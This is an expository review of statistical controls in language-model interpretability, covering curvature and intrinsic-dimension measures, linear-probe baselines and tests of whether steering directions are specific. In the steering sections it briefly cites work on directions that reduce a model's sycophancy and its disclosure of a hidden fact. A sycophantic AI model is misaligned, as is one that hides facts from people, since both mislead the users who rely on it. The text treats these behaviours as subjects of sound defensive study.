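*Ollivier–Ricci curvature* compares the neighbourhoods of two linked points. It treats each point as a pile of sand, with half the sand on the point itself and the rest spread over its 15 nearest neighbours. If W is the average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other, and d is the distance between the points, the curvature is 1 − W/d, which is high when the neighbourhoods overlap.

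Gaussian clouds have positive curvature on this measure, so a positive value alone is uninformative. The released GloVe embedding had an average curvature of 0.167, compared with 0.075 for its covariance-matched null, and Word2Vec averaged 0.134, compared with 0.052 for its null. Both embeddings therefore have more overlap than their covariance explains.

The skip-gram results show why this isn't yet evidence about language. Skip-gram exceeded its null by 0.101 when trained on Wikipedia and by 0.092, or 91% as much, when trained on shuffled Wikipedia, which no longer contained any sentences.

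The other measure, *Gromov's δ*, concerns hierarchy. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the distances within its two pairs. δ is half the difference between the two largest sums. It is zero for distances along the branches of a tree. *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (Khrulkov et al., 2019) treats a low δ relative to the cloud's diameter as a sign that data suit hyperbolic space, which expands outwards as a branching tree does.

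Quigley found a ratio of 0.095 for GloVe, against 0.107 for the null, and 0.086 for Word2Vec, against 0.100. Both are within two standard deviations of the null mean, so a low ratio in these embeddings is not evidence of hierarchy. However, the ratios were slightly below the null in every sample of words, so there could still be a weak effect.

The null's standard deviation also understates the uncertainty. Two samples of words from the same GloVe embedding gave curvatures three null standard deviations apart. Quigley estimates that a safe result must be about seven standard deviations from the null. The dimension deficits and curvature excesses in the released embeddings were 23 to 146 standard deviations from it.

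### What else shuffling changed

A shuffled-text model should ideally match the original in everything except context. Neither method came close, which limits what the shares can show.

Skip-gram trained on shuffled text spread its vectors almost evenly over the space, with a participation ratio of 256 out of 300, compared with 127 for the original model. It also developed *hubs*, words that are among the nearest neighbours of many others. Its best-connected word had about 900 links, compared with 74 in the original. Neighbourhoods overlap when they share a hub, and this measure counts the overlap as curvature. The original reached nearly the same excess with few hubs, so its curvature probably has a different cause. The 91% figure shows that an excess of this size can arise without context, but not that word frequencies caused 91% of the original's excess.

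GloVe's participation ratio instead fell from 96 to 11 on shuffled text. GloVe fits its vectors to the logarithm of how often two words appear near each other. In shuffled text, that count is roughly proportional to the product of the two words' frequencies, so its logarithm is roughly a sum of two terms, one for each word. This leaves little for the 300 dimensions to represent. Quigley suspects that the vectors lie along a curve from rare to common words, but hasn't confirmed it.

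The collapse also changes the null, because a covariance-matched null is thin when the cloud is thin. The shuffled GloVe models had a curvature of 0.118, higher than the original's 0.105 but lower than their own null's 0.156. Whether context raised or lowered GloVe's curvature therefore depends on whether one subtracts the null. Quigley treats the GloVe result as a bound on what frequencies and training contribute, not as an exact division.

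The result for local dimension is more robust, because for both methods the model trained on intact text has the lower dimension with or without subtracting the null. But it comes from only one part of Wikipedia, with a single original model per method.

### The effect of vector length

These results also depend on scaling the vectors to length 1. Without scaling, shuffled skip-gram keeps 73% of the deficit in local dimension instead of 13%, and the released GloVe embedding also looks much more tree-like, with a δ ratio of 0.047 against 0.097 for its null. But in the Wikipedia models, shuffled text reproduces all of this tree-likeness, so differences in frequency and vector length are enough to produce it.

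Vector length can create a trend across models. Kataiwa and colleagues (2025) found that the estimated dimension of the input embeddings in the Pythia language models rises from 27 to 122 as the models grow from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, reproduced those figures and traced the rise to a group of unusually short vectors.

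In a space with many dimensions, two typical vectors of length ρ are nearly perpendicular and therefore about ρ√2 apart, but a very short vector is about ρ away from each of them. The nearest neighbours of almost every token are therefore short vectors, all at nearly the same distance, and the estimator returns a high dimension when neighbour distances are nearly equal.

When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors, the estimates for all six Pythia models fell to between about 10 and 17, with no steady rise. Removing a random tenth raised the estimate slightly, so the fall wasn't just due to having fewer points. Putting back a quarter of the removed vectors restored the full inflation in the models tested. Scaling all vectors to length 1 worked about as well as removing the short ones.

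### Feeding shuffled text to a language model

In a language model, a token's activations depend on the text before it, so researchers can test whether a measure depends on word order in the input by giving shuffled text to an already trained model. Quigley's retraining instead tests whether the measure depends on context in the training data.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each sample of 10,000 20-token sequences, they recorded the activations at each sequence's last token and estimated the dimension of the resulting point cloud at every layer. On intact text, the dimension rose to a peak, usually in the early to middle layers. On shuffled text it stayed low at every layer, and untrained models had no peak. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different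 linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found the peak again with 100-word sequences.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak marks where a model first forms an abstract representation of the text. Simple classifiers trained on the activations support this, since they reach their best or nearly best accuracy on tests of grammar and meaning in the layers around the peak. But shuffled text is unlike anything the models saw in training, so its low dimension might reflect how a model handles unfamiliar input in general rather than the loss of meaning.

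Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, generated sentences from a template with 12 variable words. In one version they chose each word independently, and in others they chose words in fixed groups of two, three or four, which left fewer independent choices. They also shuffled the words within each sentence.

In trained models, text with more independent choices had a higher dimension. The same ordering was already present at the start of training, so it isn't evidence of learning on its own. The response to shuffling, however, was learned. Around step 1,000, the differences between the shuffled versions largely disappeared, while those between the intact versions remained. The models' scores on language tasks began to rise at about the same time.

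Shuffling also lowered the dimension estimated from neighbours but raised the number of principal components needed for 99% of the variance in the same activations. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues suggest that the neighbour-based estimate reflects meaning and the component count reflects surface variety. Their interpretation is supported by the finding that the component count, unlike the neighbour-based estimate, closely tracked in most of the models how poorly the text compressed as a computer file.

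Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found that shuffling raises the neighbour-based dimension of a cloud containing all 1,024 tokens of a single prompt. Tokens in a coherent prompt share a subject, which plausibly keeps the dimension low until shuffling breaks the connections between them. This explanation wouldn't apply to a cloud of last tokens from thousands of unrelated prompts, which have no shared subject.

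Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, used the participation ratio to compare intact and shuffled text. They ended every sequence with a full stop and shuffled only the other words, so differences at the last token could come only from context. Intact text tended to have a higher participation ratio, and untrained models had a different pattern across layers.

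| Study | Points in the cloud | Measure | Effect of shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens of many sequences | Neighbour-based dimension | Lower |
| Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues | Last tokens of many sentences | Neighbour-based dimension | Lower |
| Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues | Last tokens of many sentences | Components for 99% of variance | Higher |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Neighbour-based dimension | Higher |
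| Haim and McNamee | Tokens at or near the end of many sequences | Participation ratio | Usually lower |

The third and last rows both describe the covariance, but their results are opposite. They come from different texts and models, and they also use different measures. The 99% cutoff counts many weak directions, while the participation ratio depends mainly on the strong ones.

The fall in the participation ratio also allows a simpler explanation of Cheng and colleagues' result. If shuffling concentrates the variance in fewer directions, a Gaussian cloud with the resulting covariance would also have a lower neighbour-based dimension. Comparing each layer with covariance-matched nulls, separately for intact and shuffled text, would show whether shuffling changed anything besides the covariance.

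### Why the peak can't be a true dimension

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. The proof applies to any layer that stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, which they argue includes nearly all standard layers.

Every point within a distance r of x ends up within Cr of x's new position. The ball of radius Cr around the new position therefore holds at least as much of the data as the ball of radius r around x did. In d dimensions, the amount of data in a ball of radius r shrinks as rᵈ when r approaches zero. The layer can't make this amount shrink faster, so it can't raise the dimension.

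Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of both image classifiers and language models, including three that Schulte and Rügamer tested. The peak must therefore reflect something other than true dimension, such as how densely the available points fill the space at the distances the estimator uses. The difference between intact and shuffled text still reflects a real difference in the activations, but it isn't safe to describe it as the model expanding its representation into more dimensions.

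*Structure is in the zoom* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't limit the participation ratio, because that measure depends on the covariance. A layer can bend a straight line into a curve that runs through many directions, which raises the participation ratio even though the curve is still one-dimensional.

### Curvature of the path through the layers

"Curvature" can also describe how the path of a prompt's average activation bends from layer to layer. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) measured the angle of this path's turn at each layer. The average turn was 0.71–0.83 radians for reasoning and analogy prompts and 0.27–0.31 for small variations in wording. Pandey et al. suggest that curvature indicates how complex the computation is.

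The effect vanished in untrained models and when the layers were put in random order. The untrained models are a useful control because they show that architecture alone doesn't produce the effect. The layer-order control is easy to pass, because scrambling the order of points changes the turns of almost any smooth path, whatever the model was computing. Neither control separates reasoning from the vocabulary and length of the reasoning prompts. Shuffling the words within each prompt would keep its vocabulary and length but remove the problem to be solved.

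## When does a linear probe show that a model learned something?

A linear probe shows that training put information into a model if the probe does better on that model than on the same architecture with random weights. A probe on an untrained network can still beat guessing and shuffled labels, which researchers often use as baselines instead. The BERT sentiment probes, for example, beat guessing at every layer but did no better than probes on randomly initialized copies at any layer.

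Three common controls rule out different explanations for a probe's accuracy:

| Control | What changes | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Each example gets a random label | Test data leaked into the fitting, or one label is much more common |
| Control task | Each word gets one random label, the same wherever it occurs | The probe memorised a label for each word |
| Random-weight model | The activations come from an untrained network | The input already held the information and the architecture passed it on |

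### Why shuffled labels give chance accuracy

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, gave 16 language models a question and five documents. They trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to detect whether the documents answered the question, lacked the answer or contradicted each other. The probe's accuracy ranged from 69% to 91% across models. With shuffled labels, its accuracy averaged 33.2% across the 13 models listed for this control, ranging from 32.6% to 34.1%.

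Almost any probe would get that result. Suppose the test labels are independent of everything the probe has seen. If the probe predicts label k with frequency qₖ, and a share pₖ of the test examples carry that label, then

expected accuracy = Σ qₖpₖ

With three equally common labels, every pₖ is 1/3. The qₖ sum to 1, so the expected accuracy is 1/3 whatever the probe does. This holds for a trained model, an untrained one or a list of random numbers. On the 1,435 test examples, the accuracy of pure guessing has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, close to the 1.3 that Huq and colleagues report.

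Shuffling the labels does reveal mistakes in the set-up. If 80% of the examples share one label, a probe that always predicts it scores 80% with real and shuffled labels alike. If a researcher tries 30 layers and reports the best test score, the shuffled score is inflated too and ends up above the chance level of a third. Huq and colleagues used equally common labels and chose the layer on separate data, so their control was almost certain to score about a third.

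A more informative baseline of theirs, a classifier that used only the word frequencies of the question and documents, reached 35.6%, so the vocabulary doesn't give away the label. But Huq and colleagues created each contradiction by copying the document with the answer and changing the answer to a different name, so every contradictory set contains two nearly identical documents. A probe could detect this repetition even if the model represents no conflict. Translating the documents into another language and back left accuracy at 80–83% in two models, but near-copies would probably still resemble each other after translation. Sets with two near-copies that agree would be a better test.

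### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffling labels one example at a time also removes a shortcut available in the real task. "Dog" is almost always a noun, so a probe that recognises each word can learn its usual part of speech from the training data, even if the activations encode no grammar. This fails with shuffled labels because the same word gets a different label each time.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore designed a task that a probe can solve only by memorising words:

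1. Start from a real task, such as sorting words into 45 parts of speech.
2. For each distinct word, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in both the training and the test text.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations.

"Dog" might become a preposition everywhere. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus lucky guesses on the rest. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

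| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes tag real words equally well, but the large network can also learn arbitrary tags for most words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the network to 10 units barely lowers its accuracy and makes it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it slightly lowered the network's selectivity.

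The problem was worse for predicting which word each word depends on grammatically. In the control task, each word always attaches to the same one of three targets, which are itself, the first word of the sentence and the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. A simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0% and 82.4%.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes tag words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity is higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). The second layer's advantage comes entirely from poorer memorisation, since accuracy on random tags falls from 71.2% to 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A layer can therefore gain selectivity by making words harder to identify, without representing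 grammar any better.

Control tasks are a good way to choose a probe. But they don't involve an untrained network, so a selective probe could still be reading information that training did not create.

### Probes on 100 random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the comparison with untrained networks for three properties. Each test used 100 random copies of the model.

| Property | Model | Random weights | Layers above the random copies |
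|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All | None |
| Part of speech | BERT | All | Middle layers only |
| Location of places | Pythia-160M | All except the word embeddings | Final layers, by about 25 standard deviations |

An untrained network can look informative by chance or because its activations carry information about the input. In a smaller demonstration with 300 reviews and a BERT with random weights, some principal components of the activations correlated weakly with sentiment at p < 0.05. According to the paper, a correction for multiple testing should remove these correlations. The correction can't remove a probe's success on a random network, because the activations do carry information about the words in the review. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many candidate features, also return plausible features from random transformers.

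The part-of-speech probes used 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as in earlier work, and only those layers were significantly better than the random copies. They beat the random copies by much less than they beat always guessing the most common tag, although the paper gives the sizes only in a plot.

The other layers still contain information about parts of speech. As with sentiment, random weights preserve enough information about each word's identity for a probe to memorise the word's usual tag. Control tasks measure this kind of memorisation.

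The third experiment replicates part of *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark argued that language models learn linear representations of where places are and when events happened. The replication covers only places. For each place name, it averages Pythia-160M's activations over the name's tokens, then fits a linear regression from these averages to latitude and longitude. The measure is R², the share of the variation in location that the regression explains.

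The word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Passing them through layers with random weights lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the last layer.

A gap of 25 standard deviations can still be modest, because the random copies' scores hardly differ from each other. The text doesn't include an R² for the trained model's last layer. If it were 0.50, the random copies' floor of 0.38 would be 76% of it, and if it were 0.60, the floor would be 63% of it.

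Gurnee and Tegmark's basic claim survives this test. The null kept the trained embeddings, so the 0.45 they provide may itself be something the model learned, probably from the words that appear near place names in text. Random embeddings would show how much of the 0.45 comes from word pieces that names in the same region share. Their claim that later layers build a much better map than the embeddings is weaker. But the replication used Pythia-160M, a very small model, and Gurnee and Tegmark's main experiments used Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, so it can't show how large the floor would be in those.

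### Why rotated or projected activations are not a null

*The Dead Salmons* also lists random rotations of the activations among its cheap nulls. These can help with claims about individual neurons, but they can't test a linear probe. If R is a rotation, the activations h become Rh. A probe with weights WRᵀ then makes exactly the same predictions as the original, because

WRᵀRh = Wh

Rotation preserves length, so it doesn't change the usual penalty on large weights either. Every rotated version therefore scores the same as the real one, and the p-value is 1. A researcher who treated this as a valid test would reject every finding, including the true ones.

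A random projection multiplies the activations by a random matrix to reduce the number of dimensions. It loses some information but roughly preserves distances. Going from 768 dimensions to 256 typically changes a squared distance by about 9%, so examples that were far apart usually stay apart.

Suppose a probe scores 90% on the real activations and 85% after a random projection onto many directions. The projected activations still contain most of what the model learned, so the 85% doesn't show how well a probe would score without learning. Projecting onto a single random direction discards nearly all of that information, so it can serve as a control for a claim about one direction.

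### Test items that a lookup table can answer

An *edge probe* classifies a span of words, or a pair of spans, from their activations alone. In several studies, these probes did almost as well on random encoders (networks that turn text into activations) as on trained ones. Critics concluded that the probes were learning the tasks and revealed little about the models.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, traced much of the problem to the test data. In 17 datasets, they looked for test items that also occur in the training data with only one label. A lookup table can answer those without any activations. They then removed them and compared trained and random encoders on the rest. These are the results for linear probes on BERT, where the scores for all items follow from the percentage drops that they report:

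| Task | Items a lookup table can answer | All items: trained / random | Remaining items: trained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97% | 96.8% / 66.0% | 83.3% / 24.8% |
| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | 87% | 96.8% / 82.8% | 88.0% / 54.3% |
| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3% | 56.2% / 22.6% | 55.1% / 22.4% |
| Whether two words are grammatically linked (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 68.9% / 66.3% | 64.5% / 63.1% |

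For named entities, the gap between trained and random BERT grew from 14 points to 34. For parts of speech, it grew from 31 to 59, though only about 1,600 test words remained. With a hidden layer in the probe, the original part-of-speech gap was only 14 points, presumably because that probe memorises better. On the remaining words, the gap with that probe was 35 points.

A high baseline score can therefore hide learning. Some of the BERT layers that failed to beat random copies at tagging might have beaten them on words whose tags the probe couldn't have memorized.

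The last row is an exception, since trained and random BERT score nearly the same before and after the filtering. With RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the random version scored slightly higher on the remaining items (64.2% against 63.9%). The probe's design probably explains part of this. Ray Choudhury and Kalra average the two words' activations before classifying them, so a linear probe's score is a sum of one term for each word, which can't express whether the two words belong together. A probe with a hidden layer can, and it scored 86.7% on trained BERT and 80.1% on random BERT.

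### Could the probe be reading the neighbouring words?

A probe can beat a random network without detecting the property the researcher was looking for. Researchers usually give a probe the activations of one word at a time and assume that it can't infer the grammar from the rest of the sentence. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, showed that this assumption is unsafe by training probes to predict a word's neighbours from the word's own activations.

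In BERT's best layer for each position, the probe correctly identified the next word 62% of the time and the previous word 51% of the time. Its accuracy was 24% for words two places away and 15% for words three places away. Before BERT's first layer, where a word's activations contain no context, accuracy was 6–12%.

This led Kunz and Kuhlmann to the *context-only hypothesis*, which is that a probe uses only the identities of nearby words. If a probe can recover the previous word, "the", from the activations for "run", it can label "run" a noun even if BERT has no representation of nouns.

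The usual baselines can't rule out that the probe predicts the label from neighbouring words stored in the activations. In a control task the labels are random, so neighbouring words don't help predict them. Activations from before the first layer don't contain the neighbours. A random network does mix neighbouring words together, but training may only have made BERT store them more accurately.

The hypothesis challenges the claim that the model learned grammar, but it is compatible with learning, because storing neighbours this exactly is probably a result of training. Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that any baseline can settle the question until researchers fully understand what the activations contain. They prefer to treat activations as features that make a task easier to learn. That is a sensible way to read a single accuracy score, but a researcher could make a more direct comparison by training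 a second probe on the neighbouring words themselves. If the probe on BERT's activations did clearly better, the neighbours' identities alone would be a poor explanation of its accuracy.

### Shuffling within groups

A control can also target one particular shortcut. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied when a language model's output matrix comes to organise words by meaning, in *Learning to Read Out*. The matrix has one row per token, and the model multiplies its final activations by a token's row to score that token as the next word. They trained linear probes on these rows at successive points in the training of Pythia-160M to pick out 35 broad categories of words, such as animals.

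They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on members of a category and its accuracy on non-members. The median over the categories rose from 0.499 at initialisation to 0.874 at the end of training.

Animal words may also differ from other words in frequency or length, so a probe could succeed without any information about meaning. He et al. therefore shuffled the category labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length and other surface features.

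Suppose 30 of 200 common words are animals, compared with 20 of 800 rare words. A probe that calls every common word an animal finds 60% of the animals and correctly rejects 82% of the other words, for a balanced accuracy of 0.71. Shuffling the labels across all words gives a baseline of 0.50, which makes the probe's score look like evidence that the model learned which words are animals. Shuffling within each frequency group keeps 30 animal labels among the common words and 20 among the rare ones, so the baseline stays near 0.71.

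Of the 35 categories, 33 exceeded the 95th percentile of this control by step 512 of 143,000, and all 35 did by step 1,000. They passed a second control, based on random sets of tokens with matching surface features, at the same steps. He and colleagues also kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" from being split between the training and test data, which lowered the final median only to 0.841. Together with the chance-level value at initialisation, these results are strong evidence that training organised the rows by meaning.

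The groups have to be neither too wide nor too narrow. If a group is too wide, shuffling within it removes some of the shortcut, and the floor is too low. If a group is so narrow that it contains only animals, shuffling changes nothing.

Null baselines for sequences of checkpoints need similar care. He and colleagues found that six measures of change in the output matrix were high at the same time, early in training. To test whether this was a coincidence, they shifted each measure's whole trajectory in time, wrapping the end round to the beginning. This keeps the shape of each trajectory and breaks only the alignment between them. Shuffling the checkpoints individually would also break up each measure's peak, because values at neighbouring checkpoints tend to be similar, and would make the overlap look rarer than it is. The overlap was significant in three Pythia models (p = 0.005, 0.005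 and 0.04) but not in OLMo-2-7B (p = 0.12).

For probes on conversations or long documents, the equivalent is to shuffle labels between whole texts. Suppose ten conversations carry one label each, five of either kind, and tokens from every conversation appear in both the training and the test data. A probe can then score well by recognising the conversations. Shuffling the labels token by token hides this leak because accuracy falls to 50%, whereas shuffling them between whole conversations reveals it because accuracy stays high. The second test is coarser, since ten conversations allow only 252 arrangements of the labels.

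### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe that passes all these controls still doesn't show that the model uses the information. He et al. trained probes on Pythia-6.9B's final activations to detect whether the subject of a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" is singular or plural. By step 512 of the model's training, the probe was nearly perfect, but the model still chose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" no better than chance.

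No noun appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe couldn't have succeeded by memorising which nouns are plural. For the same reason, a probe trained only on the words of the prompt stayed near chance. The model had learned to represent the subject's grammatical number before its output matrix could express it.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, measured how well linear probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences from 32 language models. They also measured how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. None of their three kinds of probe significantly predicted which models did better overall on the second measure.

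Two of the probes predicted performance on one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words such as "herself" with what they refer to. But Agarwal and colleagues got a similar fit from a control probe trained only to recover word similarities unrelated to sentence structure. The correlation may therefore reflect the general quality of a model's activations.

The lack of an overall correlation is only moderate evidence against a relationship, because the models' accuracies all lay roughly between 78% and 86%, which leaves little variation to predict. A comparison within models avoids this problem. For some of the hardest sentences, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the one grammatical link that matters, such as that between subject and verb, and whether the model preferred the right sentence. Both succeeded or both failed in only 40–60% of cases. Unrelated outcomes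 could easily match that often, since a probe that found the link in a random half of the sentences would match the model 50% of the time, however accurate the model was.

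## Is a steering effect specific to its concept direction?

A steering effect is specific to its concept direction if other directions that disturb the model equally don't produce it. Random directions usually have much smaller effects, but they are a weak test because they are nearly orthogonal to the concept direction. In one audit of a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, other directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to it still produced 73% of its effect.

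### One random vector of equal length

When the texts behind a difference of means come in n pairs, let dᵢ be the difference in activations within pair i, and d̄ the average difference. Scaling d̄ to length 1 gives the concept direction v, and steering with a multiplier c changes the activations h at one layer, for every token after the prompt:

v = d̄ / ‖d̄‖, h′ = h + cv

The usual control adds one random vector of the same length instead, but random vectors have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B towards or away from "social" events, which change a relationship between characters, while it wrote stories. At the second-highest of six strengths, adding a direction taken from a linear probe raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. A random vector perpendicular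 to that direction lowered the share by 6.6 points, 27% as much as the subtraction did. At the highest strength, the random vector lowered it by 7.8 points.

The probe's direction still clearly beat this vector, but Jung and colleagues tested only one random vector, which they acknowledge is a limited control. The margin of error of about 4.6 either way on the 6.6 points reflects variation among 100 stories, not among random vectors. Another random vector might have raised the share. With only one, the permutation p-value can't fall below 1/2, however many stories the model writes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used two random vectors in a small steering test, so its minimum p-value was 1/3. Steering with the paper's own direction cut how often a model disclosed a hidden fact from 48% to 20%, and neither random vector did the same.

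Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts. In Jung and colleagues' pilot with Gemma-4-31B, adding or subtracting the probe's direction at the two highest strengths ruined every story. The ruined stories contained no events, so the average share of social events fell by 24 and 26 points. Random vectors of the same length ruined none. A researcher who tried only subtraction would have seen a large drop, as intended, and intact stories under the random control, so the steering would have appeared to succeed.

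Finally, random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular to the original. In d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random one has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.014 for the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3-14B. Showing that the original has a larger effect than random vectors therefore doesn't show that it has a larger effect than directions that partly resemble it.

### Matching directions by their effect on neutral text

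Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, matched directions by how much they disturb the model on unrelated text. They measured this by *KL divergence*, which compares the unsteered model's probabilities p for each possible next token with the steered model's probabilities q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

The KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions is zero if steering changes nothing, and it grows as the predictions diverge. Luo and colleagues averaged it over a set of neutral prompts to get the *off-target KL*. For each direction, they adjusted the multiplier c until this average was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour they wanted to change.

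For small pushes, the off-target KL, written κ, is about ½c²vᵀFv. The matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a push in each direction. Let s be a score for the target behaviour and ∇s its gradient, the direction that raises s fastest. Steering then changes the score by

Δs ≈ c(v·∇s) ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

If every push has the same length, a direction can have a large effect just because it disrupts the model's predictions more. For example, if vᵀFv is 100 times as large for the concept direction as for a random one, a push of the same length along the concept direction causes 100 times as much off-target KL. With κ fixed instead, a direction has a large effect only if it changes the target behaviour a lot relative to the model's other predictions.

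### Three nulls for one direction

Luo and colleagues tested a direction at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, built to make the model less inclined to agree with users regardless of the facts. On 128 questions, it shifted the model's preference between two fixed answers by 4.23 on average, on a log-odds scale. They compared it with 960 other directions at the same off-target KL, 320 from each of three nulls:

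- **Isotropic.** Random vectors with no preferred direction.
- **PCA subspace.** Random combinations of the eight strongest principal components of the activations.
- **Sign-randomized.** The average of the same pair differences dᵢ after flipping the sign of each with probability 1/2. A flip amounts to swapping which text of the pair counts as showing the concept.

| Null | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws that beat the real direction | Adjusted p | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real direction |
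|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0% |
| PCA subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25% |

Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, so the direction's effect was significant against the isotropic and PCA nulls but not against the sign-randomized one. They adjusted for multiple tests with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three, the next by two and the largest by one. The isotropic and PCA nulls had no draws above the real effect, so the unadjusted p for each is 1/321, and three times that is 0.0093. The sign-randomized null had four draws above it, so its p is 5/321, or 0.0156. It would have met the threshold with two draws above the real effect.

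The direction also had to pass a test on its weakest results, and it failed against all three nulls. On at least seven of the 128 questions, steering moved the answer the wrong way by 1.5 or more. The failure is hard to interpret because Luo and colleagues didn't establish how often this test would detect a direction that works.

### Why sign-randomized directions resemble the original

Random flips may not remove the concept from a single draw. The flipped differences average to zero over many draws, but each draw still has a direction. Matching by KL stretches each draw to full strength, so its angle to the original direction matters rather than its length.

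Let u be the original direction and εᵢ the random signs, each +1 or −1. A draw is (1/n)Σεᵢdᵢ.

1. The draw's component along u is (1/n)Σεᵢ(dᵢ·u). The signs are independent, so the standard deviation of this component is rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs.
2. By the same reasoning, the draw's length is about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n.
3. The cosine between the draw and u is the component divided by the length, so √n cancels:

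sd(cosine) ≈ A, where A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

A² is the share of the pair differences' total energy that lies along the average direction. Here A was 0.606, so 37% of the energy lay along one direction out of 5,120. The measured standard deviation of the cosine was 0.577, about 40 times that of isotropic vectors. Adding more pairs doesn't shrink the standard deviation, because its formula no longer contains n.

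The problem also occurs at other layers. Luo and colleagues simulated sign-randomized directions for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, using models from two related Qwen series. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it with a correlation of 0.98.

This null behaves strangely for a perfectly clean concept, where all 128 pairs differ by exactly the same vector. Then A is 1, and every sign-randomized draw points either along the original direction or exactly opposite to it. About half the draws have the same effect as the original, so p is about 0.5. Before rescaling, a typical draw is only 9% (1/√128) as long as the average difference, so the two would be easy to tell apart by length, but matching by KL removes that difference.

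### A valid test with little power

The permutation test's p-value is valid despite the overlap if the labels within each pair are *exchangeable*, meaning that without the claimed effect, either text was equally likely to get the positive label. The test then has the right false-positive rate whatever the angles between the directions, but the overlap reduces its power to detect a real effect.

The four draws that beat the real direction had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. The failed comparison therefore shows only that the test couldn't distinguish the direction from near-copies of itself, not that unrelated directions work equally well.

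A second experiment suggests that the test has low power. Luo and colleagues built artificial directions with known cosines to the gradient of the target score. Directions with a cosine of 0.15 didn't reliably beat all three nulls, even under a more lenient rule, but those with a cosine of 0.20 did. The real direction's cosine was 0.154, so the test would probably miss a direction about as closely aligned with the gradient as the real one.

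Exchangeability is doubtful here because the positive answer in every pair began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". Swapping the labels therefore also swaps these words, and a direction that only makes "No" more likely could pass the test without representing anything about sycophancy.

### How much of the effect is specific?

Since the test gives only a pass or a fail, the relation between overlap and effect is more informative. Luo and colleagues calculated it after the main result was known. They pooled all 960 directions and grouped them by their cosine with the real one:

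| Average cosine with the real direction | Effect as a share of the real one |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

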